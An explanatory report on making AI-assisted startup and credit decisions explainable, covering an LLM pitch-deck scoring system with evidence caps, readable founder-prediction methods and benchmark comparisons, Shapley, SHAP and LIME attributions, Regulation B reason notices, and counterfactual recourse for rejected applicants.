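| Market | 1.5 | Whether the problem, market size and prices are realistic | Yes |
| Financials | 1.5 | Credibility of revenue plans and valuation | Yes |
| Founders | 2.0 | Expertise relevant to this problem | No |
| Traction | 1.5 | Real demand, such as signed customers | Yes |
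| Differentiation | 1.5 | A defensible edge over alternatives | Yes |

The code multiplies each rating by its weight, adds the results and divides by the sum of the weights, which is 9:

composite = (1.0 × vision + 1.5 × market + 1.5 × financials + 2.0 × founders + 1.5 × traction + 1.5 × differentiation) ÷ 9

Sapphire's investment committee agreed the weights, and nobody adjusted them to fit past results. Founders get the most weight because surveys find that venture capitalists care most about the team. Those surveys only describe investors' habits, though, and at the Chicago firm that Jang and Kaplan studied, the team rating did not predict which companies would raise large sums.

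Before computing the composite, the code caps the rating of any of the four factual categories that neither a web source nor the company register supports. The cap is 78 for an early-stage company, 60 for a growth-stage company, and 70 if the deck leaves the stage unclear. It is highest for early-stage companies because the public record usually contains less about them. The vision and founders categories are exempt because outsiders can seldom check them.

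Because of the ceiling, an early-stage company with no outside evidence can score at most 85.3, even if the model gives it 100 in everything. The limit is 80.0 when the stage is unclear and 73.3 for a growth-stage company.

A second call to the same model, known as the sceptic, then looks for contradictions and implausible claims and proposes new ratings. The code ignores any increase and limits each cut to 20 points:

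new rating = the larger of (rating − 20) and (the lower of the rating and the sceptic's proposal)

If the sceptic proposes 50 for a category rated 85, the new rating is 65. If it proposes 95, the rating stays at 85.

DealsFlow stores the ratings before and after each of these steps, the titles and addresses of the sources, and the name of the model. Months later, staff can still work out how a score was calculated without rerunning the model, which may matter in a dispute. At the screening stage, the system doesn't keep the full prompt or the text of the web pages, so staff can see which pages the model used but not what those pages said at the time.

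DealsFlow can reject a company automatically, but only a person can approve one. Anyone who overrides its recommendation must write a justification, which DealsFlow stores with the person's identity and the time.

### A rejection worked out line by line

Suppose Aldercote, a fictional seed-stage company that makes leak detectors for water pipes, sends Sapphire its deck. The model finds outside evidence for Aldercote's financials and traction, but only the deck supports the company's claims about its market and its edge over competitors, and the sceptic makes no changes.

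| Category | Weight | Model's rating | Rating after ceiling | Weighted points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision | 1.0 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Market | 1.5 | 90 | 78 | 117 |
| Financials | 1.5 | 60 | 60 | 90 |
| Founders | 2.0 | 85 | 85 | 170 |
| Traction | 1.5 | 88 | 88 | 132 |
| Differentiation | 1.5 | 82 | 78 | 117 |
| Total | 9.0 | | | 706 |

Dividing 706 by 9 gives a composite of 78.4. Without the ceiling, the total would be 730 points and the composite 81.1. If the pass mark were 80 (an invented figure), Aldercote would need 720 points. It would miss by 14, having lost 24 to the ceiling.

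The exact reason for the rejection is therefore a lack of evidence. The ceiling on the market rating alone removed 18 points. One outside source for the market would have raised the composite to 80.4, enough to pass, whereas a source for differentiation alone would have raised it only to 79.1. Aldercote's founders could see this in the table and know to look for a market source first, perhaps a water regulator's figures on leakage.

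They could not treat it as a promise, because a regulator's figures might imply a smaller market than the deck does, and the model might then lower its rating of 90. The table also shows that Aldercote would have passed with 80.1 if the model had rated its financials 70, which would have raised its lowest rating by ten points. "No outside source for the market" and "weak financials" are both true explanations of the shortfall, but the first is the better one because the company would have passed without the ceiling.

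### Why the founders got 85

The table doesn't explain the model's rating of the founders. A rating of 92 would have brought Aldercote to exactly 720 points and a pass. DealsFlow's instructions to the model describe any rating of 75 or more as exceptional or clearly strong and give no further guidance for each category. Ratings of 85 and 92 both fall in that band, so the rubric gives no reason to choose one over the other.

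The model might give the same deck a different score on a second reading, and Tang and Carson did not measure how much scores vary between runs. The model could also write a paragraph defending the 85, but only a separate test could show whether the reasons in it had produced the score.

A category's label may also misdescribe what drove its rating. A rater who is impressed by one quality often marks up the others too, which psychologists call a halo effect. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured this effect in language models that graded essays, after adjusting for the tendency of good essays to be good in several ways. The models' median correlation between traits was 0.19 on one set of essays and 0.37 on another, while the human raters' figures ranged from 0.36 to 0.59. If the same happens with pitch decks, Aldercote's 90 for its market may partly reflect how highly the model rated its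 founders. Human analysts would probably be no better, but a table with six rows makes the ratings look more independent than they are.

Adding more criteria may not help. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes research in which each new criterion created another way for the ratings to interfere with one another, while the model learned to ignore whatever the list left out.

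### How DealsFlow performed

Tang and Carson tested the system on investments that Sapphire had already made. They focused on 142 that were at least three years old, because newer companies have rarely had time to fail. By July 2026, 43 of these were worthless and 22 had returned, or were valued at, more than twice the money invested.

In the "unconstrained" version used for comparison, the same model rated the same categories from the same evidence, but without the ceiling or the sceptic.

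| Measure | Full DealsFlow | Unconstrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation between score and investment multiple (1 = same order, 0 = no relation) | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| Chance that a surviving investment outscores a worthless one | 71% | 68% |
| Chance that an investment worth over twice its cost outscores another | 79% | 73% |

The gains are small but unlikely to be due to chance. Almost all of the improvement in rank correlation came from the sceptic, because the ceiling alone raised it only from 0.381 to 0.384. Tang and Carson could not tell whether the sceptic helped because it can only lower ratings or because any second look would have helped. Both versions use the readable weighted average, so the comparison does not show whether readability reduces accuracy.

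Hindsight may explain some or all of the correlation. The searches had no date limit, so the model could read what people wrote about a company after Sapphire invested in it. Companies House supplied each company's current status, which might be "dissolved". The model's training data also ran to May 2026, after most of the outcomes. Successful companies also leave more evidence to find. The model found outside evidence for 64% of the factual categories when an investment more than doubled, but for only 38% when it became worthless. Early customers and press coverage could also produce this gap without hindsight, and the data cannot show which explanation is right. Tang and Carson warn that their figures may overstate the system's skill, and recommend testing it on new applications as they arrive.

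The test also covered only companies that Sapphire had chosen to fund, so it provides no evidence about good companies the software would have turned away. A pass mark could easily exclude such companies. The median score of the investments that more than doubled was 78.6, so Aldercote's invented pass mark of 80 would have excluded more than half of them.

In a separate study of 20 new applications, two analysts checked 240 claims in the system's reports against the cited sources. The sources fully supported 84% of the claims and partly supported another 9%. Even so, 14 of the 20 reports needed at least one correction, and the analysts found nine important issues that the reports had missed. Both analysts work with Sapphire and could see the system's scores as they checked, so the study was not independent.

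The analysts also checked the labels that trigger the ceiling. They concluded that sources could have backed 7 of the 32 categories for which the model had found no outside evidence. An error like this could have led to Aldercote's rejection. The rejection letter would still be faithful, since the missing source did lower the score, even though the source might have existed. The founders could correct the mistake if the firm showed them the label.

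### Questions, branches and code

Several other readable systems come from Vela Research, a San Francisco group linked to the venture firm Vela Partners. They are designed to identify the rare founders whose companies sell for, go public at, or raise more than $500 million. The main measure is *precision*, the share of a system's picks who succeed. *Recall* is the share of all successful founders that the system picks.

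*Rule Forest* (Griffin, Yin and colleagues, 2025) replaces ratings with yes-or-no questions. A language model looks at batches of successful and unsuccessful founders and writes questions that might tell them apart, such as whether a founder has held a top executive post at a startup. A language model then answers every question for every founder. The software drops near-duplicate questions, keeps the most useful ones and counts the yes answers. It typically selects a founder who gets six out of eight. Griffin, Yin and colleagues first called the method Random Rule Forest and presented a revised version in November 2026.

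One successful founder in the data scored seven, with the only "no" on the question about a mainly technical background. An investor can read that card in seconds and can also see which questions should be removed, such as the model's question about whether the founder was based in California.

Griffin and colleagues tested the method on 8,204 founders, of whom 158 (1.9%) had succeeded. It selected about 120 founders, of whom roughly 13 had succeeded, a precision of 10.3%. OpenAI's o3 model, which judged founders directly after seeing four worked examples, had a precision of 7.7% but found more of the successful founders. When an experienced investor wrote eight replacement questions, the method's precision rose to 16.4%, but with so few successes the improvement could be due to chance.

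A "no" on the card may mean only that the profile lacks the information, because the model must answer yes or no even then. Nobody checked its answers against the profiles. A founder who left a senior job off her profile could receive "has not held a senior post" as a reason.

A decision tree is a sequence of questions in which each answer determines the next question. A founder's path through the tree is the case explanation. In *GPTree* (Xiong, Ihlamur and colleagues, 2024), a language model proposes the questions, and the software keeps whichever best separates successes from failures at each branch. On data in which 9.9% of founders succeeded, its precision was 37.3%, or 3.8 times what random picking would achieve. Griffin and colleagues rebuilt it for their harder data and got a precision of 6.8%, or 3.6 times random picking. A wrong answer near the top of a tree sends a founder down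 the wrong branch for good, whereas in a simple count, such as an eight-question card, it changes the score by only one point.

In *From Stochastic Answers to Verifiable Reasoning* (Mahesh, Griffin and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes the scoring code and has no further role. One rule selects founders who attended a university ranked in the world's top 50 and have already sold a company or taken one public. The code reads these facts from recorded fields, so the same profile always gets the same answer. A statistical formula then gives each surviving rule a weight. Anyone who can read Python, or who trusts the short description attached to each rule, can trace a score back to the recorded facts.

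A clear rule can still rest on very few cases. The most impressive rule selects founders with a background in computer security, and those founders succeeded 6.5 times as often as average. But it matched only 0.38% of the 4,500 founders, or about 17 people, of whom about ten had succeeded. An applicant who took it as a general law of venture investing would be badly misled.

### Readable policies that a model applies

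Preuveneers, Ternasky and colleagues (2025) take a looser approach in *Reasoning-Based AI for Startup Evaluation (R.A.I.S.E.)*. They tell a language model how each of 200 founders fared and ask it to explain why. The model turns each explanation into an "if … then" rule and merges the rules into a written policy. Given the policy and a new profile, it predicts high or low success and gives a short justification.

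Precision rose from 22.5% for the simplest version to 34.6% for the full one, against 16.7% for random picking. The test set contained only 60 founders, ten of them successful. Both versions found nine of the ten, so the improvement came from 14 fewer false alarms. The step that refined the policy also used results from the test founders, so the 34.6% probably overstates the system's precision.

The policy describes the method in a form investors can read and edit, but it doesn't fix the result. If a founder meets two of a rule's three conditions, the result depends on how the model treats the partial match, and nobody can reproduce that step by hand. *Policy Induction* (Mu, Ternasky and colleagues, 2025) also puts a plain-language policy in the model's instructions. In both systems, the reader can see what the model was told to consider, but not why it gave a particular founder a particular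 score.

### Whether readable rules cost accuracy

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for readable models in a 2019 article, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. She argues that a separate explanation of an opaque model cannot match the model in every case, because if it did, it could replace the model. Some people will therefore receive false reasons, which is a serious harm in decisions such as those about bail or credit.

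Rudin also argues that a readable model need not be less accurate. She writes that when the data are columns of meaningful facts, simple and complex models often predict about equally well. Her main example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to predict reoffending, which may draw on more than 130 pieces of information. A short set of rules about age, sex and past offences predicted it about as well. She proposes that organisations selling an opaque model should at least have to report how well a readable one performs.

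Defenders of opaque models reply that much useful evidence is not tabular. They expect a model that can read free text and combine hundreds of weak signals to outperform a short checklist, and they argue that an investor who misses one huge success because the checklist was too simple has given up a large return in exchange for a clear explanation.

VCBench, a public test of founder prediction, allows a rough comparison. Chen, Ternasky and colleagues (2025), in *VCBench*, assembled 9,000 anonymous profiles of American founders, limited to what was known before each founded the company in question. They ranked systems by F0.5, a score that combines precision and recall but favours precision:

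F0.5 = 1.25 × precision × recall ÷ (0.25 × precision + recall)

Of the nine language models tested, GPT-4o did best, with 29.1% precision, 16.2% recall and an F0.5 of 25.1%. DeepSeek-V3 reached 59.1% precision but found only 3% of the successes. All nine models are more than a year old, and newer ones might do better.

Ihlamur (2026), in *When Career Data Runs Out*, tried a one-item checklist that predicts success if the founder has sold a company or taken one public before. He also built a statistical model from 28 facts about each founder and listed other systems' results.

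| System | How it reaches a result | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ihlamur, one rule | Checks for a previous sale or listing | 28.9% |
| Ihlamur, full model | Adds up 227 small one-fact rules | 28.1% |
| Griffin and colleagues, early version | Counts a language model's yes answers | 28.1% |
| Mahesh and colleagues | Weighs rules written as code | 25.0% |
| GPT-4o | Language model judges directly | 25.1% |
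| Mu and colleagues | Language model applies a written policy | 34.0% |
| Verifiable-RL | Language model trained with rewards for correct predictions | 36.6% |

Small differences in this table mean little, because the systems were not all tested on the same founders. GPT-4o's score ranged from 22% to 28% across six subsets. This is also why Ihlamur's single rule ranks above his full model in the table. On the same 900 founders, the full model scored 30.3% and the single rule 28.9%.

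The figure for generated code is doubtful. Mahesh and colleagues write that their final system outperforms GPT-4o, but only its precision is higher (37.5% against 30.0% on their data), not its reported F0.5. They report an F0.5 of 25.0%, while their precision and recall give about 29.8%. Averaging across subsets might explain some of the gap, or one of the numbers may be wrong. They also chose their rules using data on all the founders before testing, which would tend to inflate the result.

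On this evidence, Rudin is right when the alternative is a general language model. A firm that replaced a readable checklist with a 2025 model of that kind would have lost the reasons for its scores without gaining accuracy. Griffin and colleagues found something similar when they compared their simple count with a formula that learned a weight for each question. The count had an F0.5 score of 9.7% and the formula 9.8%. But the margin of error is wide enough that the count's true score could be about a third lower than the formula's.

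Simple counts also gave more consistent reasons. When Griffin and colleagues trained both methods on samples with only 15 successes, two versions of the weighted formula shared just 13% of their questions, while two versions of the count shared 51%. A founder assessed with the formula could have received a quite different explanation if the firm had trained it on a slightly different set of companies. Accuracy followed the same pattern on Kiva, a crowdfunding site for small loans. The formula was slightly better at spotting loans that would fail to attract enough money, but the count overtook it when Griffin and colleagues made failures rarer in the data.

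The accuracy objection is stronger when the comparison is with the two leading systems on VCBench, which score about five and eight points above the best readable one and leave the final judgement to a language model. Ihlamur concludes that career data contain no more information than his model extracted, but those two results, from the same benchmark, suggest that the data do contain more.

A much larger advantage for opaque models appears in *From Limited Data to Rare-event Prediction* (Kumar, Yin and colleagues, 2025). Their combination of several models reached 10.3 times the precision of random picking, which means that about four in five of the founders it picked succeeded. They compare this with 9.4 for GPTree, but that figure comes from a private version that Xiong and colleagues did not test as carefully as the version that scored 3.8.

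That result would settle the dispute if it held up, but it looks too good. The system also predicted companies' total funding with an average error below 4%, which is hard to believe for forecasts based on early information. Kumar and colleagues describe no step that removes facts learned after a company succeeded, and such facts can make predictions much more accurate. When Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4o profiles with little more than the founders' names removed, its F0.5 rose from 25.1% to 36.4%, and they suspect that it was mostly recognising people.

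A random forest combines the votes of many decision trees, usually far too many to read. *Predicting Founder Success Without an LLM* (2026) describes its random forest as fully interpretable, but the reasons come from a separate calculation that divides the prediction among the inputs. The forest's F0.5 was 24.6%, so on this benchmark it was less readable than the question about previous sales and listings and also scored lower.

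That question is clear enough that its defect is easy to see. In Ihlamur's data, 84% of successful founders had never sold or listed a company, so the rule would have rejected all of them. It would also have rejected Hollin's founders, even if they had gone on to succeed. A better rule needs evidence about the product, the market and the customers, which code can use only after somebody has recorded it as facts in columns. If a firm wants software to judge that evidence straight from a pitch deck, a language model will have to supply ratings like Aldercote's 85, and readers will be able to follow only what the code does with those ratings, not how the model arrived at them.

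## Calculating which inputs moved a score, and what would have changed it

When a model's calculation is too complicated to follow, its owner can rerun the model on altered versions of an application and see how the score changes. An *attribution* uses these reruns to divide the score among the inputs, for example 20 points to a company's revenue and 15 to its founder. A *counterfactual explanation* uses them to find a change that would have produced a different result, such as four more paying customers. Both methods require analysts to make choices of their own, so two careful analysts can give the same applicant different reasons.

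### Dividing a score among its inputs

Suppose Aldercote, the fictional maker of leak detectors, applies to a second VC firm, whose model was trained on thousands of past deals. The model gives Aldercote a score of 75. The firm wants to know how much of the score comes from Aldercote's revenue and how much from its experienced founder. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume Aldercote is typical in every other respect.

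The firm cannot just delete the revenue, because the model needs a value in every field. Instead, it puts in the revenue of a typical applicant. The typical applicant is the *baseline*, the case with which the attribution compares Aldercote. The firm then scores four versions of the application:

| Inputs taken from Aldercote | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither revenue nor founder | 40 |
| Revenue only | 55 |
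| Founder only | 50 |
| Both | 75 |

The score is 40 with neither input, 55 with revenue alone, 50 with the founder input alone, and 75 with both. Revenue therefore raises the score by 15 points if the firm includes it first and by 25 if it includes it second. The founder input raises it by 10 or 20, depending on the order. The two separate effects sum to 25 points, but including both inputs adds 35. The extra 10 points come from the combination, and someone has to decide how to divide them between the two inputs.

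The usual solution is the *Shapley value*, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 as a way to share the gains of a cooperative game among its players. It averages each input's effect over all the orders in which the firm could put the inputs in:

revenue = ½ × (55 − 40) + ½ × (75 − 50) = 20

founder = ½ × (50 − 40) + ½ × (75 − 55) = 15

Each input's credit equals the points it adds on its own plus half of the 10 shared points. The credits add up to 35 points, which is Aldercote's lead over the typical applicant.

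For any number of inputs, the formula is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here φᵢ is the credit for input i, and n is the number of inputs. S is a set of other inputs, |S| is how many it contains, and the sum runs over every possible S, including the empty one. The term v(S) is the model's score when the inputs in S come from the applicant and the rest come from the baseline. The fraction is the share of all possible orders of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before i. The credit φᵢ is therefore the average change in the score when input i is switched from the baseline's value to the applicant's, taken over every order in which the inputs could be switched one at a time.

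Shapley proved that his rule is the only one that meets a short list of conditions. For example, the credits must add up to the total, and an input that never changes the score must get no credit. This is a strong argument for the formula, but the conditions don't determine which baseline to use.

### How the baseline changes the leading reason

Now suppose the firm compares Aldercote with a typical company it has funded. The score with neither input from Aldercote rises to 65. It is 66 with only Aldercote's revenue, 72 with only its founder, and still 75 with both.

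revenue = ½ × (66 − 65) + ½ × (75 − 72) = 2

founder = ½ × (72 − 65) + ½ × (75 − 66) = 8

The leading reason for Aldercote's score is now its founder's experience instead of its revenue, although the model and the score are the same. Funded companies in this example have almost as much revenue as Aldercote, so revenue no longer sets it apart, but its founder is still unusually experienced.

Both attributions are correct. The first explains why Aldercote scored higher than an ordinary applicant, and the second why it scored higher than a company the firm usually backs. "Mainly because of its revenue" is an incomplete explanation without the comparison. A firm that wanted to play down its preference for experienced founders could report accurate numbers but choose a baseline that makes founder experience look less important.

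### SHAP and LIME

An exact Shapley calculation needs a score for every combination of inputs. Two inputs need four scores, and six need 64. Kumar and colleagues' startup model has 63 inputs, so it would need about nine quintillion scores for each company.

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, makes the calculation practical. One version, Kernel SHAP, scores a sample of the combinations of inputs and estimates the credits from that sample. Another, Tree SHAP, uses the structure of decision trees to avoid trying every combination. SHAP normally compares the applicant's score with the average score over a set of background records, so whoever chooses those records determines the baseline.

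LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) makes many slightly altered copies of an application, has the model score them, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results, with the closest copies counting most. The weights in that sum, which serve as the explanation, describe how the model behaves on applications similar to this one. That can differ greatly from how the applicant compares with somebody else.

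Suppose a model adds 20 points once a company's revenue passes £100,000 and nothing after that. For a company with revenue of £300,000, small changes in revenue don't affect the score, so LIME would give revenue almost no weight. A Shapley attribution measured against a company with no revenue would give revenue 20 points. The LIME result would correctly show that a little more revenue won't help, but it would mislead an investor who wanted to know why this company outscored one with no sales.

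Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, rule out LIME for refused loans on similar grounds. A refused application may be far from any accepted one, and a simple sum that fits well near the refused one may fit badly over that distance. Such methods can also be unstable. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites research by David Alvarez-Melis and Tommi Jaakkola in which small perturbations led to different explanations of the same prediction.

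These methods are easiest to apply when the inputs are facts in a table. If a language model rates a whole pitch deck, an analyst could treat each slide as an input and remove slides in every combination, but a 15-slide deck would need 32,768 ratings. Many of the shortened decks would make little sense, and the model might rate the same deck differently on another run. Analysts sometimes look instead at attention weights, the numbers that govern how much a language model draws on each word, but *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* warns that these weights are not explanations.

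### Inputs that move together

Companies with more revenue usually have more customers and more staff as well. Such correlations cause trouble for attributions in several ways.

Related inputs split the credit for a score. Suppose revenue gets 12 points and the founder gets 8. If the database records revenue twice, as an annual and a monthly figure, the model may rely on both equally. Each would then get 6 points, and the founder would become the leading reason only because revenue was recorded twice.

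Analysts can avoid this by treating related inputs as one. In *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) group an applicant's credit limit, balance and utilisation (the share of the limit in use). They note that a group's contribution to the score generally differs from the sum of its members' contributions, so a lender has to calculate it separately. The group's contribution also does not show which input is responsible. If "revolving credit" is the leading reason, the balance may be too high or the limit too low.

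The wording matters legally because Regulation B requires specific reasons. In a circular it has since withdrawn, the CFPB (2024) gave the example of an algorithm that refuses applicants because of their profession. A lender that gave "insufficient projected income" as its reason would probably break the rule, even if it believed that profession was broadly related to future income.

When inputs are correlated, the calculation can also include companies that couldn't exist. If the software takes revenue from the applicant and the number of customers from the baseline, it may run the model on a company with £300,000 of sales and no customers. The model wasn't trained on any company like that, so its score could be almost anything, but the score is still included in the average.

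To prevent this, the software can fill the gaps with values that usually accompany the inputs it has already put in. But it can then credit an input merely for being correlated with others that matter. Sudjianto and Burakov show this in a simulation of credit records, where they knew the true formula for the risk of default. When they removed the direct effect of instalment debt from the formula, its average credit among refused applicants fell only from 0.129 to 0.116 (in log odds, a standard scale for default risk). A US lender that filled the gaps this way could give as a reason for refusal a factor its model did not use, which Regulation B forbids.

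### What attributions have shown about startups

Published attributions for startups have so far described models more than individual companies. Kumar and colleagues used data on 10,825 founders to calculate each input's share of their model's total predictive weight. The list of fields in which a startup operates had the largest share, 15.6%, followed by the number of founders, which had about ten times the weight of education level.

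These percentages describe how the model works overall, so a founder cannot tell from the 15.6% whether being in agricultural sensors raised or lowered her score. They also come from a model whose accuracy looks implausibly high. Kumar and colleagues suggest adding SHAP in the future.

Investors are at least curious about case explanations. Vestberry, which sells software to venture funds, has advertised a 50-minute workshop in which Michael Mansfeld of HPI Ventures shows investors how to build a simple model from startup data and explain its predictions with SHAP. The announcement gives no results.

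None of this work measures how often a different baseline would change the leading reason given for a startup's score. The best figures come from consumer credit, where lenders have for decades had to choose which reasons to give. Those figures may not carry over to startups, whose records are shorter and less uniform.

### How US lenders choose the principal reasons

Regulation B lets a lender choose how to identify the principal reasons for a refusal. The CFPB's official commentary describes two acceptable methods for a credit score. The lender can find the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average for applicants who scored at or slightly above the pass mark, or below the average for all applicants. Any other method is acceptable if it produces results substantially similar to either of these.

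Suppose that Hollin Sensors applies for a bank loan and scores 57 on a scorecard with a pass mark of 70:

| Factor | Hollin's points | Average of applicants who narrowly passed | Hollin's shortfall | Average of all applicants | Hollin's shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years trading | 10 | 12 | 2 | 22 | 12 |
| Cash flow | 15 | 24 | 9 | 19 | 4 |
| Owners' credit history | 20 | 21 | 1 | 27 | 7 |
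| Existing debt | 12 | 17 | 5 | 17 | 5 |
| Total | 57 | 74 | 17 | 85 | 28 |

If the bank gives two reasons, they will depend on which applicants it compares Hollin with. It will name cash flow and existing debt if it uses applicants who narrowly passed, or years trading and the owners' credit history if it uses all applicants. The two possible notices have no reason in common, although each follows a method from the commentary.

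The methods differ only in their baseline. When a score is a plain sum, as here, an input has the same effect whatever order the inputs are changed in, so its Shapley credit is the applicant's points minus the baseline's. The shortfalls in the table are therefore Shapley credits with the sign reversed. Under the commentary, a lender also may not leave out a factor that was a principal reason, but the comparison group determines which factors are principal.

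The commentary is stricter about veto rules. If a single factor, such as a declared bankruptcy, automatically leads to refusal, the lender must disclose that factor, and it has no baseline to choose.

For models whose inputs interact, Nair and colleagues at Wells Fargo proposed calculating Shapley values against one accepted application, a procedure the bank later applied to patent. They report that lenders commonly set the baseline at or near the best possible value of every input, and suggest that a median would be more reasonable. When an applicant is compared with a perfect one, the main reason given is whichever input is furthest from perfect, even if most successful applicants have the same weakness.

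*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) argues for a baseline close to the pass mark. A refusal notice has to explain why the lender refused an application rather than approving it, and should help the applicant see where the application fell short. In the example, Hollin would reach 71 and pass if it matched the narrowly successful applicants on cash flow and debt. In the other notice, the main reason would be the company's young age, which the founders can't fix through effort.

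### When similar baselines give different reasons

A lender that uses a baseline near the pass mark must still choose which applicants near the mark to include. Sudjianto and Burakov tested how much this choice matters. In each of five simulations, they trained a model, set a cutoff that refused the riskiest 20% of applicants, and calculated reasons for 400 refusals. They compared each refused applicant with 50 people who had narrowly passed. In one version they picked the 50 at random, and in the other they picked the 50 whom the model's decision trees had sorted most similarly to the refused applicant.

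Changing the comparison group changed the leading reason for 32% of the refused applicants. When Sudjianto and Burakov kept the same comparison group and replaced the model with the true risk formula, the leading reason changed for about 7%. Rebuilding the model with other software changed it for 3 to 6%. In this simulation, then, a lender that focused on perfecting the model and picked the comparison group casually would have neglected the choice that affected the reasons more.

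One refused applicant had recently fallen more than 90 days behind on an account and was using 53% of her available credit. (The simulated applicant has no sex, but "she" is easier to follow.) A positive figure means that the factor made her look riskier than the comparison group:

| Factor | Random applicants who narrowly passed | Most similar applicants who narrowly passed |
|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 1.87 | 0.61 |
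| Revolving credit | −0.07 | 1.14 |
| Age of credit accounts | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| Recent applications for credit | −0.18 | 0.02 |
| Instalment debt | −0.13 | −0.01 |
| Public record | −0.13 | 0.00 |
| Total (before rounding) | 1.76 | 1.75 |

The randomly chosen group used an average of 53% of its available credit, the same as she did, so her credit use could not explain why she had failed. The similar applicants all had late payments too, but used only 27% of their credit. Sudjianto and Burakov picked this case because the change was unusually large.

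The same case shows how an accurate reason can mislead. When she was compared with the random group, only late payments and the age of her accounts counted against her, so a notice with two reasons would have included both. Her oldest account was more than 24 years old, and Sudjianto and Burakov had built the simulation so that, among people using much of their credit, a shorter history meant lower risk. Her notice could say only "length of credit history", and she would naturally assume that hers was too short.

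A notice based on Shapley values can also leave out the most useful correction, as an example from Shanklin and colleagues shows. Suppose that a short credit history and high credit use together add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything without the other. Late payments add 3, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley formula splits the 4 evenly, so each factor in the pair gets 2, and a notice that lists the two largest factors names late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either factor in the pair would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either factor in the notice. If the figure for credit use was a clerical error, an applicant who read the notice would have no reason to check it.

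Ranking factors by how much the score changes when each one changes alone would solve this problem but create another. If either of two faults is enough to trigger a penalty, an applicant with both gains nothing by fixing only one. The ranking would give neither fault any weight, even though together they caused the whole penalty. Regulation B has no rule for how a lender should divide such joint effects.

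### Searching for the smallest change that passes

A counterfactual explanation avoids the problem of dividing credit, because it only has to find a change that would have been enough. The software looks for the altered application that is closest to the real one and still passes:

minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) ≥ T

Here x is the applicant's set of inputs, x′ is the altered set, f is the model's score and T is the pass mark. The function d measures the size of the change. A common choice is

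d(x, x′) = Σ |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ÷ sᵢ

where sᵢ is the typical spread of input i among applicants. Dividing by the spread puts customers and months on a comparable scale. The software doesn't need to understand the model. It can alter the inputs, rerun the model, and keep the smallest change that passes.

Suppose Hollin applies to the VC firm that gave Aldercote 75. It scores 54, below the pass mark of 60. Hollin has three paying customers and enough cash for eight months, and neither founder has sold a company before. For a company like Hollin, the model adds 1.5 points for each extra customer, 1 point for each extra month of cash, and 10 points if a founder has sold a company. The spreads are 4 customers, 6 months of cash and 0.5 previous company sales.

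| Change | New score | Size of change |
|---|---|---|
| Four more paying customers | 60 | 4 ÷ 4 = 1 |
| Six more months of cash | 60 | 6 ÷ 6 = 1 |
| Two more customers and three more months of cash | 60 | 2 ÷ 4 + 3 ÷ 6 = 1 |
| A founder who has sold a company | 64 | 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2 |

Three of the changes are equally small, so there is no mathematical reason to choose one over the others. If the software reports only the first one it finds, the founders may conclude that they need six more months of cash when four more customers would also be enough.

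The measure of size also affects the answer. If the spread for customers were 5 rather than 4, adding four customers would have a size of 0.8 and would be the smallest change. The firm has to choose d, just as it has to choose a baseline for an attribution, and the founders are unlikely to know that it made a choice. Showing them several different routes would help, and would take the firm little extra work once it had built the search.

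Nair and colleagues considered using the nearest passing application as the baseline for Shapley values, which would combine the two methods. They thought this was the most favourable choice for the applicant, but saw difficulties. The lender estimates its pass boundary from data, so the exact position is uncertain. Each applicant would also have a different baseline, which could be hard to explain to many customers.

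### Changes that founders can make

A counterfactual can be true but useless. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) gives the example of a 55-year-old credit applicant. An attribution might show that age contributed 40% towards the refusal, and a counterfactual might show that the lender would have approved an applicant aged 50 or younger. The applicant can't act on either because they can't change their age. *Recourse* means steps the applicant can take, such as cancelling some credit cards.

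To find recourse, the software must also require that x′ belong to a set of achievable applications. Some inputs are fixed, and others, such as a company's age, can move in only one direction. Hollin's founders can't change the fact that they have never sold a company, though they might recruit a co-founder who has. Six more months of cash is a poor suggestion because it amounts to advising them to find money elsewhere before asking this investor for it. The remaining suggestion is to gain four more customers, perhaps from among the nine farms that use the sensors without paying.

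Even this may fail, because changing one input can change another. If Hollin hires a salesperson to win the four customers and spends two months' worth of cash on the salary, it gains 6 points but loses 2, and fails again with 58. Sound advice would require information about what winning a customer costs, which a model trained only to predict success does not contain.

The founders could also sign up four farms at a token price, which could raise the score without improving the company. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes counterfactuals as the explanations closest to what a rejected applicant can use, but also the most useful to anyone who wants to game the model. A firm can reduce this risk by checking the facts behind an input, for example by counting a customer only after a full-price payment.

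### Recourse that expires

Winning four customers might take Hollin a year, and by then the firm may have retrained its model. Suppose the new model still starts Hollin at 54 but adds only 1 point per customer. The founders would then do everything the firm suggested and score 58.

Sudjianto and Burakov's simulation suggests this could happen often. They rebuilt their credit model with two other software packages, and all the versions were about equally accurate. But of the applicants who narrowly passed under the original model, 13% failed under one replacement and 18 to 22% under the other, even though each model approved the same share of applicants overall. A smallest-change search places the applicant exactly on the pass mark, where such differences matter most.

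The firm can add a safety margin by searching for changes that bring the score to at least T + m. With a margin of 3 points, it would have told Hollin to win six customers rather than four, and Hollin would then have reached 60 under the new model. With a margin, though, some founders will do more work than they needed to.

A margin helps less when the pass mark depends on the other applicants. A grant funder with money for 30 projects effectively sets its pass mark at the score of the 30th-best proposal. If it tells every rejected applicant how to gain 6 points and they all do so, the pass mark may also rise by about 6 points, and most will be rejected again.

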